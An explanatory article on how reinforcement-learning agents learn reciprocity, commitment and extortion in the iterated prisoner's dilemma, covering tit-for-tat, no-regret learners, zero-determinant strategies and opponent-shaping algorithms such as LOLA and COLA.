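# Commitment and Reciprocity Learned by Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learners

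## Repeated games, best responses and learning opponents

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, two or more agents learn at the same time in a shared environment, and each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. Some agents trained this way learn to reciprocate cooperation, to punish defection even when doing so lowers their own reward, or to hold out for a larger share until the other side gives in. Researchers study these behaviours mostly in one small game, the prisoner's dilemma, because they can calculate exactly what each pattern of behaviour earns in it.

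### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, use these payoffs, with the player's own payoff first in each cell:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Player defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

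Cooperating therefore lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. This literature calls the other player the "opponent", even where the two have interests in common. Whatever the opponent does, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating. So both defect and get 0, although both would get 1 if they cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

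In a repeated game, a player can react to what the opponent did before. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the Prisoner's Dilemma at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in 1950; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts the history. If the number of rounds is fixed and known, perfectly rational players still have no reason to cooperate. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so cooperating in the round before cannot affect it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. For this reason theorists mostly study games without a known end. They weight future payoffs by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a payoff t rounds away is multiplied by γ^t. One can also read γ as the probability that the game continues for another round. A payoff of 1 in every round is then worth 1/(1 − γ) in total,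 which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

A strategy for the repeated game (a *policy*, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) could depend on the whole history of play. Much of the work uses memory-one strategies, which depend only on what both players did in the last round. Five probabilities of cooperating describe such a strategy completely: one for the first round and one for each of the four things that can have happened in the round before. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, list the familiar strategies in this form:

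| Strategy | First round | Both cooperated | Only the opponent defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Pavlov | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, even though the entrants in the second had all seen the results of the first. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after an opponent's defection with some probability q. Pavlov repeats its last move after a payoff of 1 or 2 and switches after 0 or −1.

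### Why retaliate?

Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat. A player who always cooperates earns 1/(1 − γ), and one who always defects earns 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is at least as good when γ is at least 1/2, since then 1/(1 − γ) ≥ 2. No mixture of cooperation and defection beats the better of these two strategies. Each act of cooperation lowers the player's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 2 in the next round, which is worth 2γ today, so it brings a net gain only when γ exceeds 1/2. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in a Nash equilibrium when γ is at least 1/2.

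Now set γ to 0.9 and let one of the two, Ann, defect once by mistake. Ben cooperated in that round, so Ann, who copies, will cooperate in the next one whatever Ben does. If Ben lets the defection pass, both cooperate from then on and he earns 10. If he retaliates, as tit-for-tat prescribes, he gets 2 in that round. Then Ann copies his defection while he copies her cooperation, and he gets −1. The two keep trading places, and Ben's total is

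2 − 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 − … = (2 − γ)/(1 − γ²) = 1.1/0.19 ≈ 5.8.

Even if Ben retaliated once and then cooperated forever, he would earn only 9.2, so he should forgive if he only has to decide what to do now. This means that tit-for-tat is not *subgame perfect*. It is a best reply to itself from the start of the game, but not from every position the game could reach.

Ann would have earned 10 from that round on if she had not defected. If Ben forgives her, she earns 2 at once and 9 from the cooperation that follows, for a total of 11. If he retaliates, she gets the same alternating sequence that he does, starting with her own defection, and earns 5.8. Ben's readiness to retaliate therefore turns her gain of 1 into a loss of 4.2. If Ben forgave everything, Ann could defect in every round and earn 20, leaving him at −10. Although each act of retaliation lowers Ben's own payoff, he benefits from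 being a player who retaliates, provided that Ann knows this about him or can learn it. If nothing could ever change Ann's policy, retaliating would not benefit him.

Grim trigger avoids this awkward structure. Under this strategy, both players defect forever once anyone has defected, and defecting is the best response to a permanent defector. However, one mistake ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if two tit-for-tat players occasionally err in a long game, their long-run payoff is the simple average of the four outcomes, which here is 0.5 per round instead of 1.

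Some forgiveness helps, but only within limits, because a mistaken defection looks the same as a deliberate one. For games without discounting, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) show in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* that a player who looks only at the opponent's last move and always returns cooperation can forgive up to a share 1 − c/b of defections before the opponent gains by defecting, where c is the cost of cooperating and b the benefit it confers. With the payoffs used here, that share is half. Murase and Baek searched for deterministic strategies that restore cooperation after an error and never let the opponent come out ahead. They found none with one round of memory and 8 out of 65,536 with two rounds.

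### Acts and policies

An *act-level best response* is the action that earns the most from this point on, given how the opponent will actually respond. After Ann's mistake, that action is to forgive. A *policy-level best response* is the policy that earns the most from the start of play against a given opponent policy. Tit-for-tat is a policy-level best response to itself.

But unconditional cooperation also earns 10 against tit-for-tat, just as tit-for-tat does, because the two policies differ only after a defection, and without mistakes no defection occurs. Under the policy-level standard, an agent may therefore retaliate but has no reason to. Useless dispositions can also meet this standard. Against a permanent defector, a policy that would start cooperating if the opponent cooperated in round fifteen does exactly as well as plain defection, because the opponent never cooperates.

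This suggests a problem for any method that improves a policy based on its reward against the opponent's current policy.

### Naive learners

Policy gradient methods, a standard family of reinforcement learning algorithms, are of this kind. A policy has adjustable numbers, called parameters, which amount to the five probabilities for a memory-one strategy and may number in the millions for a neural network. The method works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the agent's expected return, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that raises the return fastest. If there is no formula for the return, the agent plays many games and makes the actions that preceded high returns more likely.

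Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, define a naive learner by the update

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₁,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' parameters, V₁ is the first player's expected discounted return and δ sets the size of the step. The derivative holds θ₂ fixed. Meanwhile the opponent is taking a step of its own, partly in reaction to θ₁, and the update leaves that out. This omission is all that "naive" means.

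Two naive learners usually end in mutual defection. Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs on the game above with 2 subtracted from every payoff, so that mutual defection gives −2 and mutual cooperation −1. The agents learned to defect in every state and averaged −1.98 per round. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) used a cruder learner, which tries a slightly altered strategy and keeps it if its own payoff rises. From 100,000 random pairs of starting strategies, about 6% reached mutual cooperation, and pairs that started out defecting never stopped.

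Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, explain why algebraically. They define an opponent's *degree of reciprocity* as r = p − q, where p is the probability that it cooperates after the player cooperates and q is the probability that it cooperates after the player defects. If the player cooperates slightly more often, the opponent's cooperation rate changes by r times as much. Without discounting, each extra unit of cooperation therefore lowers the player's payoff by 1 directly and raises it by 2r through the opponent's response, which is a net gain only when r is above 1/2. With discounting, the return arrives a round late and the threshold becomes 1/(2γ), or about 0.56 at γ = 0.9. If p and q are drawn at random, r averages zero and exceeds 1/2 only one time in eight. A typical learner therefore starts out against an opponent that reciprocates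 too little for cooperation to raise the learner's payoff, and its gradient lowers both of its own cooperation probabilities. The opponent's gradient usually does the same. Once both always defect, r is zero on each side and neither player can raise its payoff by making a small change alone.

The same algebra implies that when the opponent reciprocates strongly, the gradient raises the learner's probability of cooperating after a defection as well as after cooperation. If the learner already returns nearly all cooperation, only the probability of cooperating after a defection can rise much, so its own degree of reciprocity shrinks. Reciprocity in one player thus trains its opponent towards unconditional cooperation, which makes defection profitable again. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) reports this drift in a related game, whose players can condition their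 choice on the other's. Naive learners started from a policy that answered cooperation with cooperation about 95% of the time and defection with cooperation about 5% of the time. The naive gradient near that policy pointed towards unconditional cooperation.

Learners do sometimes reach cooperative strategies. In a population of 2,500 gradient learners, all playing one another, Wolfe and Plotkin found that identical learning rates led to universal defection, whereas varied learning rates led to generous tit-for-tat. Slow learners kept their high reciprocity while reciprocity among the others collapsed, and the population later recovered around them. Isolated pairs had no such group to recover around. Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each state, can also lead to cooperation. According to *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the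 Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), a Q-learner playing against itself can arrive at Pavlov, but only under particular assumptions. In the paper's simulations, dropping one of them was enough to lose the result.

### Choosing how to learn

If the opponent learns, an agent can also optimise its return over the course of that learning. Meulemans and colleagues describe a "meta-game" in which one long episode contains many ordinary games, and a naive opponent updates its policy between them. The agent's objective is the sum of its returns over the whole series. The opponent's learning process is then part of the environment, and the agent chooses a rule for how to play and change over the series, which is in effect a learning rule. A best response at this level is the rule with the highest total return as the opponent learns.

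If Ann is a naive learner, Ben's retaliation benefits him by influencing what she learns. When he plays tit-for-tat, his degree of reciprocity is 1 and her gradient points towards cooperation, but when he forgives everything, it is 0 and her gradient points towards defection. Choosing behaviour for its effect on an opponent's learning is called *opponent shaping*, and an agent trained to take that learning into account is *learning-aware*. The LOLA algorithm of Foerster and colleagues, for instance, anticipates the opponent's next update. Whether an agent that retaliates to shape its opponent still maximises expected utility depends on whether we treat it as choosing an act, a policy or a learning rule.

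### Recognising a learned disposition

Two agents that cooperate in every round might both have learned tit-for-tat, both have learned grim trigger, or both be unconditional cooperators. They might also be one tit-for-tat player and one unconditional cooperator. The cooperation rate is 100% in all these cases, and the returns are identical. A low rate doesn't identify the strategies either. After Ann's mistake, she and Ben each cooperate half the time, though both reciprocate perfectly.

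Evidence of reciprocity has to come from states that agents rarely reach in normal play, such as when the agent has cooperated and the opponent has defected, or when the opponent then returns to cooperation. Foerster and colleagues report the probability of cooperation separately for each state, which allows a comparison with tit-for-tat. If the policy is a neural network, one can instead force a defection during the game and watch what follows.

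Policy gradient learning changes behaviour in a state only to the extent that play reaches it, so a response in a state never reached in training may be left over from the random starting values. The response is more likely to have been learned if it recurs across independent runs with different starting values. Its strength also matters. An agent that cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation and 60% after defection reciprocates, but with r of only 0.3, and an opponent that learns will still get more reward by defecting. Naive learning can also erode reciprocity, so a policy observed at the end of one training run may be gone after the next.

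Reciprocity also differs from commitment to an unequal demand. *Commitment* means holding to a policy even when departing from it would earn more, so that others adapt to it. Tit-for-tat does this on equal terms. A committed player could instead cooperate with probability 0.8 after the opponent cooperates and never after it defects. The opponent still does best to cooperate every time, since r is 0.8, but in the long run it earns 0.6 per round while the committed player earns 1.2. This is an example of an extortion strategy. It responds to defection just as tit-for-tat does and differs only in how it treats an opponent who has cooperated, so a test that measures only the response to defection would miss the difference. People do seem to notice it. In the experiment reported in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014),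 extortioners outscored every one of their human opponents but earned less than generous players did, because the humans refused to cooperate fully with them.

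## Theory: the best fixed policy against an opponent that learns

Ben's retaliation against a learning Ann benefits him only if he keeps to it. A game with a single round shows most simply why holding to a policy can pay. Ben chooses a row, Ann chooses a column, and Ben's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Whatever Ann does, Top earns Ben 1 more than Bottom. Ann therefore expects Top and answers with Left, and Ben gets 2. This is the only Nash equilibrium. But if Ben commits to Bottom and Ann knows it, she prefers Right and he gets 3. He does even better by committing to a coin toss between the rows. Both columns are then worth 1/2 to Ann, and if she breaks the tie in his favour, he averages 3.5. To avoid relying on the tie-break, he can commit to playing Top with probability 0.49, which makes Right strictly better for her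 and gives him an average of 3.49.

A player's *commitment value* is the most they can get by committing to an action, or to a random mixture of actions, when the other player then best responds. Economists call this the Stackelberg value. It is never lower than the player's payoff in a Nash equilibrium. In this game, Ben's commitment value is 3.5.

Bottom is not a best response to anything Ann can play, whereas tit-for-tat is at least a policy-level best response to itself. As with retaliation, Ben gains from playing Bottom only through its effect on Ann. In a single round, this requires Ann to believe his announcement that he will play Bottom. If she learns over many rounds, he can keep playing Bottom until she adapts.

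### Learners with no regret

Theorists have proved this for a broad class of learners, which they define by *regret*. Let aₜ be Ben's action in round t, bₜ Ann's action and u her payoff. Her regret after T rounds is

max over b of Σₜ [u(aₜ, b) − u(aₜ, bₜ)],

which is the amount by which her best single action, played throughout, would have beaten what she earned. A learning algorithm is *no-regret* if this total grows more slowly than T against every possible sequence of opposing actions, so that regret per round shrinks towards zero. The sum takes Ben's actions as given, so a no-regret learner is naive in much the same way as a gradient learner.

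A common no-regret learning algorithm is multiplicative weights, which plays each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the total payoff the action would have earned so far. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected regret per round after n rounds is at most 2√(ln k / n) (Hartline, 2026, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*).

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a player who faces any no-regret learner can get an average payoff arbitrarily close to the commitment value by repeating the same mixture in every round, if the game is long enough. Say Ben plays Top with probability 0.4. Left then earns Ann 0.4 on average and Right earns her 0.6, so each round of Left adds 0.2 to her regret. If Ann uses multiplicative weights, her total regret over 10,000 rounds stays below 167. She can therefore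 play Left in at most about 830 rounds, and Ben averages at least 3.23.

The proof also shows why the horizon matters. If Ben plays Top with probability 0.49, Ann loses only 0.02 each round she plays Left, and the same bound allows her more than 8,300 such rounds out of 10,000. Ben would need about a million rounds to bring the bound down to 8% of rounds. These are worst-case figures, and a learner will often settle sooner against an opponent that never changes. The more of the gains Ben demands, the less reason Ann has to go along with him, and the longer she may take to learn to do so.

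### Earning more than the commitment value

Some no-regret learners are open to worse treatment than this. Deng and colleagues give an example in which Ann has three actions; the small payoff in the top left cell is set here at 0.01:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Ben's commitment value is 0. He earns something only when he plays Bottom and Ann plays Right, but if he commits to Bottom more than half the time, she prefers Middle.

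Now suppose Ann always plays whichever action would have earned her the most so far, and Ben plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. After the first half, Left would have earned Ann a total of 5, Right 0 and Middle −500. Five rounds into the second half, Left no longer leads. Middle is still at −495 and only catches up with Right at the very end. So Ann plays Right for about 495 rounds, and Ben earns 2 in each of them, or about 0.99 per round over the whole game.

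Deng and colleagues show that a strategy of this kind works against every *mean-based* learner, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose total payoff has fallen well behind another's. Multiplicative weights and several other standard algorithms are mean-based.

Ann's regret in this example is zero. She earned nothing in total, and no single action would have earned her more. Yet in nearly half the rounds she played Right against an opponent who was always playing Bottom, when Middle would have paid her 1 each time. *Swap regret* picks this up. It compares her earnings with what she would have earned by replacing each of her actions with another throughout, for instance Middle wherever she played Right:

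max over π of Σₜ [u(aₜ, π(bₜ)) − u(aₜ, bₜ)],

where π assigns a replacement to each action. An algorithm has no swap regret if this total, too, grows more slowly than T.

Against such a learner, Ben cannot beat his commitment value by more than a vanishing amount per round. If Ann has no swap regret, Right must be nearly a best response to the mixture of actions Ben played in the rounds when she played Right. By definition, no mixture to which Right is a best response gives Ben more than the commitment value. The same holds for her other actions, and therefore for the whole game. The bound also holds against any no-regret learner with only two actions, because with two actions no regret implies no swap regret. For larger games, a general method converts a no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret.

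*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) adds the converse: if an algorithm does not keep swap regret low, there is a game in which an opponent can earn substantially more than the commitment value against it. So no strategy does better than the best fixed policy against a learner with no swap regret, but against other learners, changing policy midway, as Ben did after round 500, may earn more.

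Finding the best such sequence can be harder than finding the best fixed commitment, which Ben can compute efficiently by solving a few linear programs. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, for a broad range of mean-based learners no efficient algorithm can always come within a certain fixed loss per round of the best sequence, even when it knows the learner's rule exactly. The proof uses specially built worst-case games, so good sequences may still be easy to find in small games.

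### From single moves to whole strategies

None of this helps Ben in the prisoner's dilemma if Ann's algorithm chooses between the two moves one round at a time. Defection dominates within a round, so Ann's regret grows every time she cooperates, and a no-regret learner must almost entirely stop cooperating, even against tit-for-tat. The regret calculation treats Ben's cooperation as given, even though he cooperated because she had.

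The results become useful when Ann learns which *strategy* to use for a whole repeated game, as the naive opponent does in the meta-game of Meulemans and colleagues. Each "round" in the theorems is then an entire repeated game, and Ben commits to a rule for responding to her. We can then ask what is the most Ben can demand.

### Extortion strategies

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) introduced a family of memory-one strategies that comes close to the limit. The game is endless, without discounting, and has the conventional payoffs of 5 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone.

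Let v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ be the long-run shares of rounds in which both players cooperate, only Ann defects, only Ben defects, and both defect. Let p₁ to p₄ be Ben's probabilities of cooperating in the round after each. Ben cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of all rounds. One can also work out this share from what happened one round earlier, which gives p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄. In a long game the two must agree, so

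(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0.

*Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) states this as Akin's lemma. It holds however Ann plays, even if she remembers the whole game or changes her strategy during it. Press and Dyson's longer derivation used determinants, which is where the name "zero-determinant" strategies comes from.

Ben controls all four coefficients. Suppose he sets each of them to

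φ × [(his payoff − 1) − χ × (her payoff − 1)]

for the outcome in question, where φ is a small positive number and χ is the *extortion factor*. The left side of the equation then adds up to φ times the same expression in the two long-run average scores, s_Ben and s_Ann. Since it must equal zero,

s_Ben − 1 = χ(s_Ann − 1).

Ben's gain over mutual defection is thus always χ times Ann's, and she can do nothing about the ratio. With χ = 3, the probabilities come out as follows:

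| Last round | Ben's payoff − 1 | Ann's payoff − 1 | Ben's minus 3 × Ann's | Probability that Ben cooperates | With φ = 1/26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4φ | 11/13 |
| Only Ann defected | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13φ | 1/2 |
| Only Ben defected | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7φ | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any φ up to 1/13 keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1, and Press and Dyson use the midpoint. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, with χ = 1 and φ = 1/5. Its four probabilities are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the two players' scores are equal.

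Ann does best against Ben by always cooperating. The only outcomes are then mutual cooperation and Ben defecting while Ann cooperates. Ben moves from cooperation to defection with probability 2/13 and back with probability 7/26, so he cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds and defects in 4/11. He averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and Ann averages 21/11, or about 1.91. Their gains over mutual defection are 30/11 and 10/11, as the factor of 3 requires.

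As χ grows, Ben's score against a full cooperator approaches 13/3, or about 4.33, while Ann's falls towards 1. No commitment could get him more, because Ann can always secure 1 by defecting in every round, and no combination of the four outcomes gives Ben more than 13/3 without pushing her below 1. Extortion strategies therefore come arbitrarily close to Ben's commitment value in this repeated game. They also have the near-tie problem. At χ = 30 Ben could get 4.26, but Ann would gain only 0.11 per round by switching from full defection to full cooperation.

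Extortion is a commitment in the full sense, because Ben's strategy is not even a policy-level best response to the policy it produces in Ann. Once she has learned to cooperate unconditionally, he could earn 5 per round by always defecting. Extortion is better for him only because she would learn to stop cooperating if he always defected.

### Why a naive learner gives in

Suppose Ann starts out defecting in every round, so that both players get 1. If she cooperates once, she gets 0 instead of 1 in that round. She then goes back to defecting, and Ben cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26. If he does, she gets 5 instead of 1, and he cooperates again with probability 1/2 after each round in which he cooperated and she defected. On average, she gets 5 in 7/13 of a round, which adds 28/13, or about 2.15, to her score. This is more than the 1 she lost, so occasionally cooperating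 after mutual defection raises her score, and a gradient learner starts to do it. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating once would gain her 4 for a loss of 1, which is a much stronger incentive.

From then on, because the relation between the scores is fixed, any change that raises Ann's score raises Ben's three times as much. Press and Dyson simulated a learner that raised its score in small steps against an extortioner with a factor of 5. They varied how easily the learner could change each of its probabilities, and every run ended at the maximum scores, 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for the learner. They had no general proof, but *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2021) credits one to Chen and Zinger and extends the analysis to games with discounting. Ann ends up never defecting in actual play, though her strategy need not be to cooperate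 unconditionally.

A policy can respond to what the opponent did and still not produce this effect. Press and Dyson also describe strategies that fix the opponent's score. If Ben cooperates with probabilities 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 after the four outcomes, Ann averages exactly 2 per round whatever she does, so her gradient is zero and she learns nothing from playing him.

### What the proofs assume

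To choose his commitment in the opening game, Ben has to know Ann's payoffs. If he doesn't, he can try different mixtures and watch how she responds, but this may take a long time. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) constructs games in which finding the right commitment against a certain mean-based learner takes a number of rounds exponential in the number of Ben's actions. Such a learner weighs its whole history, so each new test has to outweigh all the earlier ones. In the same games, Ben can find the right commitment much faster against a learner with no swap regret, although that learner is harder to exploit.

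According to *Playing against no-regret players* (2022), a committed player facing two no-regret learners can earn less than the ordinary commitment value, because the learners need not settle into a Nash equilibrium with each other. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) notes that no learner with a spending limit can guarantee low regret against every sequence of opposing actions, so the protection that low swap regret offers has no direct counterpart in budgeted games.

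Extortion depends on Ann taking Ben's strategy as fixed. Press and Dyson say that a player who believes the opponent can change strategy has a "theory of mind", and that the game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both worse off. Ann may refuse to cooperate in the hope that Ben will lower his factor. This makes sense only if he is watching, because if he has fixed his strategy for good, refusing just costs her money. People often refuse, which prompted Chen and Fu (2022), in *Outlearning Extortioners by Fair-minded Unbending Strategies*, to study fair strategies that don't give way to an extortioner.

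### When both sides try to commit

If learning lets the other side dictate terms, why would Ann choose to be the learner? Brown and colleagues study a game in which both players pick their algorithms before play begins. Two algorithms with no swap regret are an approximate equilibrium of that game only if their joint play can give both players their commitment values at once. In the opening example it can't: two learners end up at Top and Left, where Ben gets 2, and he would do better to stop learning and commit. The same holds for at least one player in almost every game that has no Nash equilibrium in unrandomised actions. (Zero-sum games are an exception, since commitment gains nothing there.)

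But Ann can reason the same way. If both players extort with a factor of 3, each player's gain over mutual defection must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) points out that this limits extortion within a single population, where successful extortioners increasingly meet each other. An extortioner also gains nothing against tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat forces the two scores to be equal.

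With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and assuming that two naive learners end in mutual defection, as they usually do, the long-run scores are:

| | Opponent extorts (factor 3) | Opponent plays tit-for-tat | Opponent is a naive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extort (factor 3) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3.73, 1.91 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Naive learner | 1.91, 3.73 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |

An extortioner and a learner are in equilibrium, with the players in either role, because learning is the best of the three choices against a committed extortioner and extortion is the best against a learner. Two tit-for-tat players are also in equilibrium. Some trained agents do learn to extort naive opponents. However, an extortioner that can still adapt has good reason to lower its factor to 1 when it meets a player committed to tit-for-tat, since fair terms could bring it 3 per round instead of 1. Which player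 gives way therefore depends on which is still learning after the other has stopped, and the theorems assume the answer by holding one player's policy fixed.

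## Experiments with agents that anticipate an opponent's next update

The theorems about fixed commitments do not explain how an agent could learn to make one, or what happens if its opponent is learning to do the same. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017, was the first algorithm to address these questions. It extends the naive update to account for the opponent's next learning step.

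### How LOLA works

A naive Ben climbs V₁(θ₁, θ₂), his return against Ann's current policy. With LOLA he climbs V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), the return he would get after her next update. He assumes that she will take a naive step,

Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂,

where V₂ is her return and η is the step size he attributes to her. Since V₂ depends on θ₁, so does her step.

If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

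V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

The second term is Ann's movement multiplied by what that movement is worth to Ben. Foerster and colleagues differentiate this with respect to θ₁, treating ∂V₁/∂θ₂ as a constant, and obtain the LOLA update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first added term is the ordinary naive step. In the second, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how Ann's parameters affect Ben's return, and ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ measures how Ben's parameters affect the direction in which Ann learns. If η is zero, Ben is a naive learner again.

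A stripped-down prisoner's dilemma shows what the extra term does. Let Ann cooperate with probability y in every round, whatever happened before, while Ben cooperates with probability p after she cooperates and q after she defects. With payoffs of 1, −1, 2 and 0 and no discounting, they average

- Ben: 2y − py − q(1 − y)
- Ann: 2py + 2q(1 − y) − y

Ben's naive derivatives are −y for p and −(1 − y) for q, so naive learning makes him cooperate less after either of Ann's moves. Ann's derivative is 2(p − q) − 1, so her incentive to cooperate rises by 2 per unit of p and falls by 2 per unit of q. Ben's payoff rises by 2 − (p − q) per unit of y. The LOLA term therefore adds 2η(2 − p + q) to his derivative for p and subtracts the same amount from his derivative for q.

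If all three probabilities start at 1/2, the derivatives are −1/2 + 4η for p and −1/2 − 4η for q. Once η exceeds 1/8, Ben learns to return cooperation more often and to forgive defection less often. Forgiving less raises his immediate payoff against Ann's current policy. Returning more cooperation lowers it, and he does so only because of the effect on Ann's next update.

### Tit-for-tat in 50 training runs

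Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of LOLA agents on the same game as their naive pairs, with −1 per round for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection and a discount factor of 0.96. They tested two versions of each algorithm, one that computed its derivatives exactly and one that estimated them from sampled games, which is necessary when no formula for the return exists.

| | Average return per round | Standard deviation | Probability of playing tit-for-tat |
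|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact | −1.98 | 0.14 | 20.8% |
| LOLA, exact | −1.06 | 0.19 | 81.0% |
| Naive, sampled | −1.98 | 0.00 | 20.0% |
| LOLA, sampled | −1.17 | 0.34 | 66.4% |

The naive agents defect in every state but still score about 20% in the last column, so the baseline for that measure is about 20%, not zero.

In most independent LOLA runs, the agents' behaviour resembled tit-for-tat. Both agents were likely to cooperate in the first round and after mutual cooperation. After a round in which only one of them had defected, that agent was likely to cooperate next and the other was likely to defect. Unconditional cooperators would not retaliate like this. LOLA also scored highest in a tournament against other learning algorithms on this game.

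The same update also helps in games where the players have no reason to cooperate. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, naive learners kept changing their strategies in response to each other, whereas LOLA agents settled on the equilibrium of playing heads half the time.

### The Coin Game

Cooperation takes a sequence of choices in the Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich devised, rather than the single choice of the prisoner's dilemma. A red and a blue agent move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. If both agents pick up coins of either colour, they average zero points, and both do better if each takes only coins of its own colour.

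Foerster and colleagues gave each agent a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier moves, and trained ten pairs. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This share fell to about 60% when the agents had no access to each other's parameters and had to fit a model of the opponent to its observed moves.

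Unconditional cooperators would also stick to their own colour, so later experiments with this game add matches between the trained agents and a program that always defects.

### Each agent takes the other for a naive learner

When two LOLA agents train together, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, call the resulting behaviour "arrogant" and show that it can prevent learning from converging.

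Their Tandem game shows the problem clearly. Two players choose numbers x and y. The first gets 2x − (x + y)² and the second gets 2y − (x + y)². Naive learners settle where x + y = 1, and if they start with equal numbers, both get 0. A LOLA player predicts that raising x will make a naive opponent lower y, so it raises x. The other player does the same, and neither backs down. If each attributes a step size of 0.1 to the other, x + y settles at about 1.31, and with the same equal start both get about −0.41.

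Letcher and colleagues propose *Stable Opponent Shaping*, which mixes LOLA with an older algorithm called LookAhead. LookAhead also anticipates the opponent's next step but does not try to influence it. In every game with smooth payoffs, the mixture keeps LookAhead's guarantees of converging to equilibria from nearby starting points and avoiding resting points that a slight disturbance would upset. In experiments it matched or outperformed LOLA. However, the guarantees do not determine which equilibrium the learners reach. Mutual defection, where naive learners settle, is also an equilibrium, and the guarantees do not favour tit-for-tat over it.

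A more direct remedy would be to make the assumption true. If the opponent uses LOLA, an agent could anticipate a LOLA step. But then the opponent should anticipate that, and so on without end. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, prove that this sequence need not converge. In the Tandem game with a step size of 1, the predicted steps roughly double with each further level of anticipation. COLA (Consistent LOLA) skips the regress. If f₁ and f₂ are the two players' update rules, each should be the right response to the other:

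f₁ = α · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)/∂θ₁ and f₂ = α · ∂V₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂.

COLA represents the two rules as neural networks and trains them to satisfy both equations as closely as possible. The step size α is also called the *look-ahead rate*.

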